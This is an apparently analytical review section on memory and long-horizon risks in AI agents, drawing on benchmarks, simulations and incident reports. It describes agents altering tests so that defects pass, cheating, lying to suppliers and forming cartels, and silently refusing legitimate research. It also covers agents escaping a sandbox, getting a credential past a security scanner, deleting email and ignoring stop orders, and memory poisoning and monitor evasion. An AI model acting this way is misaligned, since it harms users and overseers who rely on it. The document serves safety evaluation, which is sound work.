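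The safest design in this comparison is also very forgetful, which is a drawback. In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) tested how well memory designs answered questions about simulated users after three weeks of history and after nine. A design with a fixed memory budget led at three weeks, but its recall of early facts fell from 96 to 72 percent by week nine because it had discarded many of them. By then, a design that stores claims in a graph with their sources scored 90 percent. Spencer measured accuracy, but a safety comparison based on three weeks of history could mislead a developer in the same way.

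### How far to trust the rates

*Remembering More, Risking More* bases its main rates on test requests that at least one memory design had failed in a pilot run, so those rates do not estimate how often an ordinary user would encounter a violation. The paper describes the set as a stress test and reports that a random sample of requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The selection could also make the trend look steeper if the pilot used a well-filled memory. The chosen requests would then be ones that fail once the damaging entry is in storage, and a smaller memory would do better on them because it is less likely to contain that entry.

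An AI model also judged the replies. A human reviewer checked 855 pairs of replies and confirmed only 81 of the 161 cases the judge had labeled memory-induced. On the registrar stream, the reviewer confirmed 29 percent. The judge missed none of the cases the reviewer found, so the reported rates are upper bounds, and the true rates may be half as high or lower.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors raise all the rates equally and so can't create a trend, but their own audit gives some reason to doubt this. The judge wrongly flagged 35 of 772 safe replies without memory (about 5 percent) and 112 of 678 with memory (17 percent). In one case, it flagged the agent for leaking a patient's lab results when that patient appeared only in the retrieved memory, not in the reply. A larger memory might lead to more mistakes of this kind. The Enron results are more reassuring, because the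 judge wrongly flagged only two replies with memory there and the rates still rose.

The synthetic streams also make confusion more likely than it might be in a typical office. The registrar's students include a Michael Johnson and a Michelle Johnston, as well as siblings who share a surname, because the researchers wanted chances for confusion spread evenly over time. Some of the violations the judge counts are minor, such as an inappropriate tone or a reply that contradicts an earlier one. The study is good evidence that memory can cause harm without an attacker and that the choice of design can change the rate severalfold, but it is weak evidence about how often such harm occurs in practice.

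A second experiment in the same study used a program instead of an AI judge to detect leaks. The researchers tested developer assistants on two platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw, which keep their memory in plain text files. They put unique fake credentials in the agent's environment, and the program checked whether any appeared in the agent's replies, files or tool logs. In each of 20 tests, the agent had written itself a note about a routine job, such as a health check, and following the note exposed credentials. The researchers kept the note the same while increasing the unrelated memory around it from zero to 20,000 tokens.

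Violations increased with memory in all seven combinations of model and platform tested. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Haiku's rate rose most and Opus's least, and no agent pointed out the problem. GPT-5.4 leveled off at 0.10 on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 on SecLaw. That is two tests out of 20 versus six, which could be chance. The agreement across all seven combinations is more convincing, even though they shared the same tests. The added memory covered routine work on configurations and services, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having more memory from that of having read a lot about that kind of work.

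### Checking what the agent retrieves

A memory-induced violation requires the agent to retrieve an unsuitable entry, so a monitor can check the retrieved entries before the agent replies. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the people and details in a request with those in the retrieved entries, and also uses the entries' ages and similarity scores. It detected 97.0 percent of memory-induced violations on the medical stream and 98.4 percent on the registrar stream.

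The monitor also raised many false alarms. The researchers report F1 scores, which combine the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that were correct, of 0.692 on the medical stream and 0.573 on the registrar stream. These scores imply that only about 54 and 40 percent of alarms were correct, so a harness that ignored the agent's memory after every alarm would often discard useful information. The monitor also learned from the AI judge's labels, about half of which the human reviewer rejected, so it may partly predict the judge's mistakes.

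In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a monitor on more direct evidence. They replay an agent's task with one retrieved memory entry neutralized and record whether the agent's behavior changes. Once trained, the monitor estimates this effect for each entry before the agent acts, without replays, so the harness can remove a single entry and keep the rest. They designed the monitor for misleading or malicious entries, and it may work less well on ordinary notes that have become unsuitable.

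### Personal preferences in professional work

The office assistants often failed by using information about the wrong person, but an agent can also misuse correct information about the right person. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes to skim novels. When this user asks the agent to merge a large product catalog, the agent sets the validation mode to "quick" instead of "comprehensive."

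MemDrift is a set of 105 scenarios in which an agent calls a professional tool while its memory contains remarks about the user's private life. The remarks reveal a trait such as impatience, thrift or comfort with risk, but have no bearing on the task. The researchers measured the share of important settings that changed from the value the agent chose without memory to a worse one. Across eight models, the share was 0.38 to 0.83 with these memories and 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. The researchers scored the results with fixed rules rather than an AI judge.

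These results depend on a search for bad cases, in which an AI model rewrote each scenario over several attempts to make GPT-5.2 drift as much as possible. The researchers say the result measures susceptibility, not how often drift occurs in use. To check how much the tailoring mattered, they gave each scenario the memories written for a different one with the same trait. The effect was 85 percent of its original size in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 41 percent in GPT-5.4.

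Drift persisted with three common frameworks for managing memory, which often dropped the personal context of a remark and stored it as a general preference. The model also seems to treat such remarks as instructions. In Llama 3.3 70B, the memories shifted internal activity in the same direction as an explicit instruction to be, for example, quick or frugal. Reversing the shift restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 calls.

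The researchers then scanned 6,062 real tools and flagged 10 percent as having settings that such memories might affect. They induced drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools but only 3 of 50 unflagged ones. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of worsened settings from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the 0.07 with neutral memories. A separate filter removed every misleading memory in MemDrift, where the private remarks are clearly irrelevant. On 50 harder cases, it kept only 61 percent of the relevant memories and let through 10 percent of the irrelevant ones.

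### Habits learned from success

Many agents store lessons from successful tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through ordinary programming tasks for three rounds and record strategies that helped. The agent refused 99.4 percent of requests for malicious code before this, but only 54.4 percent with the strategies in its context. It produced working malicious code for 20.6 percent of requests, up from 0.6 percent, so fewer than half of the lost refusals led to a successful attack.

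Agents can also learn to pursue whatever earned praise before. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory linked an action with satisfied customers. In one, a service agent had learned that refunds bring good ratings, and it offered refunds to people who hadn't asked for one. In another, a medical agent recommended deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated the previously rewarded action against someone's interests in over 60 percent of cases, and never did so without the memory. The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the figure doesn't show how often agents would develop such habits themselves.

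In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether any long addition to the context would have the same effect. They removed the stored experience, all of which came from harmless tasks, and lengthened the agent's instructions by the same amount. The table shows the share of harmful web tasks that each agent carried out.

| Model | No stored experience | With stored experience | Longer instructions instead |
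|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Longer instructions made little difference, so the content of the experience must explain most of the increase. Zhao and colleagues attribute the increase to a bias toward action. Records of completed tasks show an agent how to proceed but contain no examples of when to stop.

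Agents' greater competence explains part of the shift from safe to unsafe behavior. In a household simulation, 18 to 39 percent of these changes, depending on the model, occurred mainly because the stored examples taught the agent to format its commands correctly, which let it complete harmful tasks that had previously failed for technical reasons. Adding records of refusals to the memory made agents safer but also made them refuse harmless requests, so a developer who tries this needs to test for both effects.

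### Notes that go further than the user did

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Trap* that agents readily write notes like the coding agent's "fine to delete old files without asking." The researchers gave Claude models minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent then wrote a note for future sessions. One agent wrote that the user doesn't want confirmation before actions such as deletions, and ended the note with "Just proceed."

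The researchers loaded the notes into new sessions with much higher stakes, where checking first would have revealed a problem. In one session, the agent could send a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check less than 1 percent of the time before acting. With the notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66 to 81 percent of episodes and Opus in 35 to 58 percent, depending on the set of tasks. Although the notes came only from coding chores, they had about as much effect on everyday tasks as on coding tasks.

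The agent can make a mistake of this kind when writing a note or when reading it. If the note covers situations that the user's original instruction did not, the agent wrote it too broadly. If the agent applies the note to situations the note does not cover, it misread a note that was narrow enough. A full transcript of the original session covers the same situations as the instruction, so any harm it causes must come from how the agent reads it.

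Transcripts led to unsafe actions in 10 to 60 percent of episodes for the same two models, and notes usually led to more. On tasks with a single decision, notes led to unsafe actions 4 to 20 times as often as transcripts did, while on batches of routine decisions the two had similar effects. Of 599 notes, 93 percent were broader than the user's instruction, but how broad a note was did not consistently predict how often it led to unsafe actions. A reviewer who reads only the text of the notes would therefore have trouble identifying the dangerous ones.

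Liang and colleagues also studied a habit that was correct when the agent learned it. The agent repeatedly encountered correct programs with outdated tests, and properly updated the tests. The researchers then gave it 50 cases where the test was right and the program, a safeguard such as an access check, was broken. The agent should have left the failing test alone and reported the problem. In 82 percent of episodes with its own notes, Claude Sonnet 5 instead changed the test so that it no longer caught the defect. The rate was 1 percent with transcripts and 3 percent with no memory. After one earlier repair session, the rate with notes was already 54 percent. In a case where the broken program gave administrator rights to unknown users, most of the altered tests, across five models, required the program to let such users delete things.

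The same notes increased cheating much more in some models than in others. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 all cheated 28 to 30 percent of the time without memory. With notes, the rate rose by 4 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6, 16 for Sonnet 5, 19 for Opus 4.7 and 45 for Opus 4.8, which then cheated 74 percent of the time. A developer who tested the four models only with an empty memory would have missed these differences.

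Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, barely changed, from 18 to 19 percent, so newer models may be less prone to this failure. But after users had complained about overly gentle feedback, Fable 5's notes led it to find flaws in over half of a set of sound arguments, compared with at most 4 percent without memory. The high-stakes tasks were simulated, and the researchers designed them to fall outside what the user had permitted. They also loaded each note automatically, whereas a real agent with thousands of notes might never retrieve that one. The experiments therefore show how an agent uses an overly broad note after it is loaded, but not how often an agent would retrieve one.

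### Misleading memories and biased feedback

The experiments described so far used memories that were accurate, or at least began with an accurate record. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts with a memory that already contains misleading entries, which look reasonable but leave out a warning or generalize from one good outcome. In 108 of the benchmark's cases, the agent answers questions covering 36 kinds of risk in seven fields such as health and finance. In another 83, it carries out a task with tools. In each case, each of nine models receives three related requests in a row, and the system stores each response before the next request. In some runs, a simulated user also praises risky shortcuts and complains about caution.

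Averaged across the models and both types of case, the table of results gives failure rates of about 76, 80 and 80 percent over the three rounds without the biased feedback, and 75, 85 and 88 percent with it. (The text of the paper gives 75.9, 75.2 and 80.1 percent, and 71.6, 84.9 and 87.8 percent. Its first-round figures differ by four points even though no feedback has arrived yet, which suggests that the table is more reliable.)

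The increase over three rounds may not mean that the memory is getting worse, because the Enron problem also applies here. Xie and colleagues also ran some models without memory, and the results for Qwen3-32B without feedback illustrate the problem.

| Qwen3-32B failure rate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, no memory | 50.5% | 71.7% | 66.7% |
| Questions, with memory | 85.2% | 91.7% | 89.8% |
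| Tool tasks, no memory | 78.3% | 83.1% | 89.2% |
| Tool tasks, with memory | 77.1% | 86.9% | 89.2% |

Misleading memory clearly made the model less safe on the questions but made almost no difference on the tool tasks. The failure rate on the tool tasks rose by 11 percentage points even without memory, presumably because the later requests were harder. Comparing runs in the same round gives a better measure of the effect of biased feedback, which added about 5 points in the second round and 8 in the third.

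Warnings in the agent's instructions lowered the average first-round failure rate on questions from 76 to 56 percent but did little for the tool tasks. Giving agents a way to correct their own memory, along with web search for the questions, generally helped more, cutting Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-round failure rate on questions from 67 to 19 percent. But the agents became worse at spotting misleading entries in later rounds, so such correction may be less effective over a long deployment. All nine models are now well behind the leading ones. An AI judge graded the results, and the researchers had checked it on only 50 responses.

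### Planted memories

An attacker may need to plant a false or harmful entry in an agent's memory only once. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, explain that the agent can retrieve it in any number of later sessions, long after the original message or web page is gone. The agent may do nothing wrong in the first session except store the text. Tests that reset the memory between sessions would miss the problem, as they would with the coding agent's false note about a verified backup.

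Lin and colleagues warn in their survey that published success rates for these attacks are not comparable between studies, because the attackers have different kinds of access and the researchers count success differently. In one study cited in the survey, attacks succeeded 77 percent of the time once the agent had retrieved the planted text, but only 36 percent of the time overall.

As a defense, a system can check who is responsible for an entry before storing it, and record where the entry came from. It can also retrieve only entries that the current user is allowed to see, and require separate permission for important actions, whatever the memory contains. Spencer's experiments suggest that recording sources helps. A design that stored other people's claims as claims, with the name of whoever made them, never presented planted text as fact in 42 trials, while designs that stored everything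 as plain facts sometimes did. Those trials covered only 14 questions, and the planted text was not adapted to the defense. Summaries can hide an entry's origin, so that a stranger's claim later looks like something the user said.

Undoing the effects of a bad memory entry is difficult because the agent may already have used it to write summaries, lessons and new procedures. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which deleting harmful procedures recovered little of the agent's lost performance. Also deleting everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it. Thorough deletion can also destroy a lot of good material. In another study, removing 1 percent of the turns in a set of conversations erased 73 percent of the derived memories when the system had summarized whole sessions, but under 4 percent when it had summarized four turns at a time. A developer who finds a planted entry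 therefore can't assume that deleting it returns the agent to the state in which it passed its tests, and would need to retest it with the remaining memory.

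## Simulated long deployments

The experiments described so far rarely followed an agent through a whole job. A simulation can fit months of work into a few hours, because software simulates the customers and suppliers and advances the calendar. The agent's early decisions also affect the problems it faces later.

### Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts language models in charge of a simulated vending machine, with $500 in cash and a fee of $2 a day. The agent finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders goods by email, and tells a second agent when to restock the machine and what prices to set. Another model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula determines each day's sales from the prices, the weather and the day of the week. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

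Most runs used about 25 million tokens, but the agent saw only the latest 30,000 at a time. The total is so large because the model reread its recent history at every step. Older information was available only if the agent had saved it in its notes.

Each task was easy, yet every model failed in some runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of them, averaged a final net worth of $2,218 over five runs, but its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. A person who made a single five-hour attempt finished with $844.

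The breakdowns usually began with a small misunderstanding. A wholesaler's email gave a delivery date, and the agent assumed the goods had arrived that morning, although they were due later in the day. When the second agent couldn't find them, the first concluded that something had gone badly wrong. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Agents rarely recovered, but in one run Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up at around message 245 and worked out more than 800 messages later that its goods had arrived.

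Sonnet's failed run lasted only about 18 simulated days, so a short test with a single delivery might have exposed the misunderstanding, but it would not have shown how rarely agents recover from it.

The final balance doesn't distinguish harmless breakdowns from harmful ones. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing actions instead of taking them, and the business sat idle until the run ended. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly concluded that a wholesaler had cheated it, sent increasingly threatening emails and demanded over $30,000. Both models lost money, but if the emails had been real, only Haiku would have harmed someone outside the business.

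Backlund and Petersson also looked for a link between breakdowns and the 30,000-token window filling up. Across nine models, the correlation between the average day the window filled and the average day sales stopped was only 0.167. That figure depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and filled its window on day 111. Without it, the correlation among the other eight is 0.81. Even a high correlation wouldn't show that a full window causes breakdowns, since a model that uses few tokens per simulated day would probably reach both points later.

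The paper makes a better argument from timing that input length alone is unlikely to cause the failures. The input stops growing once the context window is full, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for another 51 days on average. But the oldest messages also start to drop out when the window fills. Sonnet wrote itself a long summary every day but never retrieved any of them, so the agents may still have lost information they needed.

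### Current models and their conduct

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Vending-Bench 2*, from Backlund and Petersson's company Andon Labs, extends the job to a full simulated year and scores only the final bank balance. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens of output. In 2025, every model sharply reduced its activity after about 120 simulated days. Andon Labs now reports that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of declining performance.

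The Chinese news report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026) covers a simulation in which AI models run a vending machine for a year. It reports that in November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484 and Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628.

Andon Labs also runs an Arena version, in which several agents operate machines at the same location and can email each other. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how the models behaved toward suppliers, customers and competitors in both versions. The balances below come from the version without competitors.

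| Model | Average balance after one year | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about 30 times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

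Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. This excludes ordinary memory lapses. In one case, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts.

That happened on day 200, but in another run the same model invented a quote on day 6, so lying doesn't require a long history. These examples can't show whether it becomes more common as a run goes on. Run length matters more in the case of Grok 4.7, which recorded hiding duplicate shipments as a policy in its notes, so one dishonest decision could affect every later delivery.

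The standing instructions tell each agent that only its bank balance counts, so some of the misconduct may be a reasonable way to play what looks like a business game. However, a company could easily give a real agent a similar goal. The goal also did not require deception, since GPT-6 Astra earned more than the other four models without lying.

Behavior has also changed back and forth between model versions. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model formed fewer price cartels than earlier Claude models, showed none of their deceptive or power-seeking behavior, and made lower profits. Opus 5 then formed cartels in every game, and Opus 5.5 formed none. According to *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it. A developer would therefore have to repeat a year-long simulation for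 each new model.

Agreements between agents were also unreliable. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an Arena game in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

Andon Labs averages six runs per model, which is too few to bound a rate tightly. Six simulated years without a lie are consistent with a model that lies in up to 39 percent of runs. A run with GPT-6 Astra costs $810 in fees, so the 299 clean runs needed for a 1 percent bound would cost about $242,000, which a large developer could afford.

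### Separating age from difficulty

On day 200 of a simulated year, an agent has a longer history than on day 1, but it may also have less cash, a bankrupt supplier and a queue of complaints. If it does worse, a tester can't tell from its balance which of these is responsible. The study of Enron's mail dealt with a similar problem by giving fixed requests to agents with different memories. Here, a tester could give the cash, stock and inbox from day 200 to an agent with no history and compare how the two agents perform from then on. The scores above don't include such a comparison.

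*AutoVend* (2026), a newer simulation of vending operations, tracks performance over time and at different scales, partly because final outcomes reveal little about why agents fail. The paper also lists simulations of online shops and a supermarket, most of which score agents mainly by money. Chen and colleagues also found, across the research they surveyed, that a single final result became less informative as tasks got longer.

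Simpler simulations can hold the difficulty nearly constant. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026), in *BioBlue*, built four tasks that require balance, not maximization. In the simplest, the agent keeps a level close to a target:

next level = current level + amount the agent adds + random change

The random change is a whole number from −5 to +3, so the level falls by one unit per step on average, and the agent needs to add back only about that much. Each unit it adds earns one point. But when the level is more than 10 units from the target, the agent loses ten points for every unit of distance, or 110 points at a distance of 11. In the other tasks, the agent keeps two such levels steady, harvests a resource that regrows, or divides its effort between two goals with diminishing returns.

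The researchers ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini ten times each, with 100 steps per run. Some runs went well to the end. In many others, the model acted sensibly for tens of steps, then began to add more and more, or pursued one goal and neglected the other. The models' input showed the penalties at every step, and this behavior brought no benefit. The context window was far from full.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified these patterns partly by reading the logs. Ten runs are also too few to estimate a failure rate precisely. If five of ten runs failed, for example, the true rate could be anywhere from 19 to 81 percent.

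The design still gives evidence about the effect of age. In the simplest task, the rules and the range of random changes are the same at step 90 as at step 10, so a late failure is unlikely to be due to harder work. The researchers suggest that the models copy their own past actions, much as Arike and colleagues proposed for goal drift. But a single overshoot also leaves the agent in a worse position, and a fresh agent starting from the same level might do no better. Both models are small and from 2024, so current models may not fail this way.

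### The Agent Drift projections

Two widely quoted figures about long-running agents, that drift affects nearly half of agents and that it reduces task success by 42 percent, come from *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026). The paper modeled 847 workflows in which several agents share office work such as financial analysis. Vending-Bench simulates the business but uses a real language model to make the decisions, whereas *Agent Drift* also simulates the agents' behavior, using what it calls the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper describes its results as projections, although a passage on limitations refers to data from "enterprise applications in financial services."

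Rath obtains the figures as follows:

1. Treat the first 20 interactions of each workflow as its normal behavior.
2. Score later behavior from 0 to 1 on 12 measures, such as how consistently the agents choose tools and how often people correct them, and combine these into a weighted average.
3. Count a workflow as drifting when this average stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.
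4. Compare workflows that score below 0.70 with workflows that score above 0.85.

By 600 interactions, nearly half of agents are projected to show one type of drift, a gradual departure from the original intent. The median workflow had only 127 interactions, so the projection at 600 depends on the longer workflows.

The 42 percent is the relative difference between success rates of 87.3 percent in the stable group and 50.6 percent in the drifting group. It compares the two ends of the scale and leaves out everything between them, so it is not the average effect of long use. If half of all workflows were in each group, the overall success rate would be 69 percent. Other differences follow partly from the definitions, because the stability score already counts human corrections and disagreements between agents, so low-scoring workflows would tend to have more of both.

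The paper does not state its most important assumption, which is how stability changes with each interaction. In the results, the score falls by 0.08 per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 later. The simulation would project compounding errors if it assumed them, just as it would project improvement if it assumed that agents get better with practice. The very low p-values show only that the simulated groups differ from each other. Rath's claim that tests of under 50 turns capture only 25 percent of eventual drift cases would matter a great deal for safety testing, but it comes from the same simulation.

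The list of measures is a reasonable starting point for monitoring a real system, and the projections can help someone plan a real experiment. If success fell from 87 to 51 percent, comparing about 24 fresh runs with 24 aged ones would detect the fall four times out of five. Until someone runs that experiment with real agents, a developer has no good reason to use either figure in a safety claim.

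### Recognizing the simulation

According to 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench 2 as a test and recalled from a paper about the benchmark that every product has a preset price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders and paid about 40 percent more for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of its low score to this caution.

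Such suspicions can also change how honestly a model behaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The result covers one task and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that good conduct throughout a simulated year is weaker evidence of good conduct in deployment if the model recognizes the simulation. A model might also behave worse in simulation than in deployment, for example by refusing a refund to a customer it believes is simulated when it would pay a real one.

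Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* avoids the problem by having models invent businesses and compete for profit in the real world. One of these businesses, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two sales and lost $503. However, any misconduct in such a contest harms real customers, and a tester can't rerun it from the same starting point. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) shows how the operating histories of real cafes, stores and radio stations can become repeatable evaluations. A tester could then give the same real situation to an agent with months of history and to one with none.

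## Reports from agents in real use

Most evidence about long-running agents outside experiments and simulations comes from incidents that developers and users choose to report. An incident can prove that a failure is possible and that earlier tests missed it, but it rarely shows how often the failure occurs, because few people publish the number of similar runs that went well.

### OpenAI's long-running model

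In July 2026, OpenAI described limited internal use of a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing geometry claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. During the monitored internal use, it took unwanted actions that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured, and the company paused access.

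One evaluation was based on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model being tested found a significant improvement. It had instructions to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but under the contest's rules, entrants submit their work publicly on GitHub. A sandbox was supposed to block outside access. The model spent an hour looking for a way past the block, found one, and published its result. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

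OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same contest. The leak did little obvious damage, but OpenAI could not undo it, and a monitor that read the transcript the next day would have been too late to prevent it.

If OpenAI had stopped the model after 50 minutes of searching, a check for unauthorized publication would have found nothing wrong, but the transcript would already have shown the model trying to get out. A short test can therefore give some warning of this kind of failure if the tester checks what the agent is attempting as well as what it has done.

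In another incident, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. After a security scanner blocked its first attempt, the model got a login credential past the scanner. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was avoiding the scanner. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the outcome.

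Before restoring access, OpenAI made several changes:

- It built new tests from the failures it had observed. Improving the model's results on these tests also made its behavior safer in real use.
- It trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission, which included training it to remember instructions over long runs.
- It added trajectory-level monitoring, which checks where a whole sequence of actions is heading, and not only each action alone. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.
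- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI found that its models, not just this one, were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. After the training on instructions, this model stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI gives no figures for either effect. It also doesn't say whether the forgotten instructions were still in the context, so another developer can't tell from this account whether restoring them would be enough.

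OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. In one of these, the model explored its user's other machines and tried to enter some that belonged to colleagues, all without a good reason. In another, it issued a command to shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. If a safety claim were based only on actual damage, that run would count as a success, although slightly different timing could have made it a serious failure.

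OpenAI also warns that the model might not attempt the same misaligned action in a replay, partly because of chance and partly because the company could not recreate each situation perfectly. If no misaligned action gets through in a replay, the safeguards may have stopped one, or the model may not have attempted one.

OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks, but it doesn't say how many runs there were. If there were 100 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent.

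A day after publishing this account, OpenAI disclosed another incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The incident is another reason not to base a safety claim on the assumption that a sandbox will contain an agent, though it happened in testing and so doesn't show that the safeguards for internal use had failed.

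### A lost instruction in a real inbox

Summer Yue works on safety and alignment at Meta. Fortune (2026) reported in February that she had spent weeks using a test inbox to try out OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that ran on her own computer. It worked well, so she gave it access to her real inbox. She asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and told it not to act until she said so, but it started deleting emails anyway.

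The software developer Simon Willison reproduced her messages to the agent. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, but it continued. She had to run to the computer to stop it. She said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the summary lost her original instruction.

Published accounts differ on how much email the agent deleted. Fortune says it deleted Yue's entire inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* says it deleted a large part. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it reportedly tried to delete emails. All three rely on Yue's own posts. She is a well-informed witness, but nobody appears to have published the full log.

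Her explanation is plausible, because in the compaction experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, an agent with almost the same instruction sometimes deleted emails after compaction but never before it. But compaction doesn't explain why the agent didn't obey three orders to stop, since Yue sent them after the deletions had begun. The model may have read the orders and continued, or the harness may not have delivered them until the model finished what it was doing. Only the second fault could be fixed without changing the model.

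Another instruction may have contributed. Windows Central reports that a user on X suspected other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that she had already deleted all such instructions she could find in the agent's files, but that she might have missed one and had not worked that part out. With the full log, an investigator could restore the lost rule and see whether the agent still deleted anything.

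The testing lasted weeks but didn't involve enough text. The test inbox was presumably small enough that the harness never had to compact a session that mattered, so another month under the same conditions would probably have found nothing. A single session with a very large inbox might have exposed the problem in minutes.

### A refusal that spread through a notebook

Yue's agent apparently lost text that it needed, whereas agents in an experiment at Anthropic kept text that changed how later agents worked. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes the Anthropic case in a chapter on failures of the company's own safety processes, and the commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) describes the case in detail.

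Several Claude agents searched for training data that would seem harmless to a monitor but make a model misaligned. They submitted datasets to an automatic scoring system and shared a notebook. Researchers rarely spoke to the agents and mostly followed their progress through scores, datasets and summaries.

One agent became uneasy because the task amounted to finding data that could get past safety monitoring. Although it accepted that this was legitimate research in a controlled setting, it decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones, and it recorded the decision in the notebook. Later agents also stuck to refining existing techniques. The scores still looked normal. After three days, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected and read the notebook.

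Mowshowitz considers the refusal itself defensible. He argues that Anthropic had asked for something with obvious potential for misuse, and questions whether the company should want a model that goes along with such a request. He objects to Claude refusing silently, and writes that it should be free to refuse but should say when it does. He suspects a failure of process, perhaps combined with a lack of trust, more than a failure of alignment.

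The case matters for persistent memory even if the first agent made the right decision. The later agents could have reached their own view of the same task, but they read the first agent's conclusion before they started. A shared notebook does not ensure that only well-founded decisions spread. The note "fine to delete old files without asking" would reach later agents in the same way as "refine existing methods only".

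Alternatively, if these agents were copies of the same model working on the same task, several might have become uneasy independently, even without the notebook. The commentary describes the later agents as following the first, and the order of events fits that description. To measure how much the note contributed, researchers would need to give the task to similar agents that had never seen the note. Liang and colleagues made that kind of comparison for other notes and found large effects, so the notebook probably played a part here, but this case alone doesn't show how large.

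In the same report, Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from "diffuse sandbagging," in which models quietly do worse work across many tasks, is likely to be mitigated. According to the commentary's summary, the argument is that moderate slowdowns do no critical harm, severe ones would be obvious at the project level, and human researchers remain involved and skeptical. The notebook case partly supports this, since a person did notice the slow progress. But the automatic scores gave no warning, and the discovery depended on the first agent having written down its decision in plain language, which an agent that simply worked less hard would not have done.

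### Long conversations

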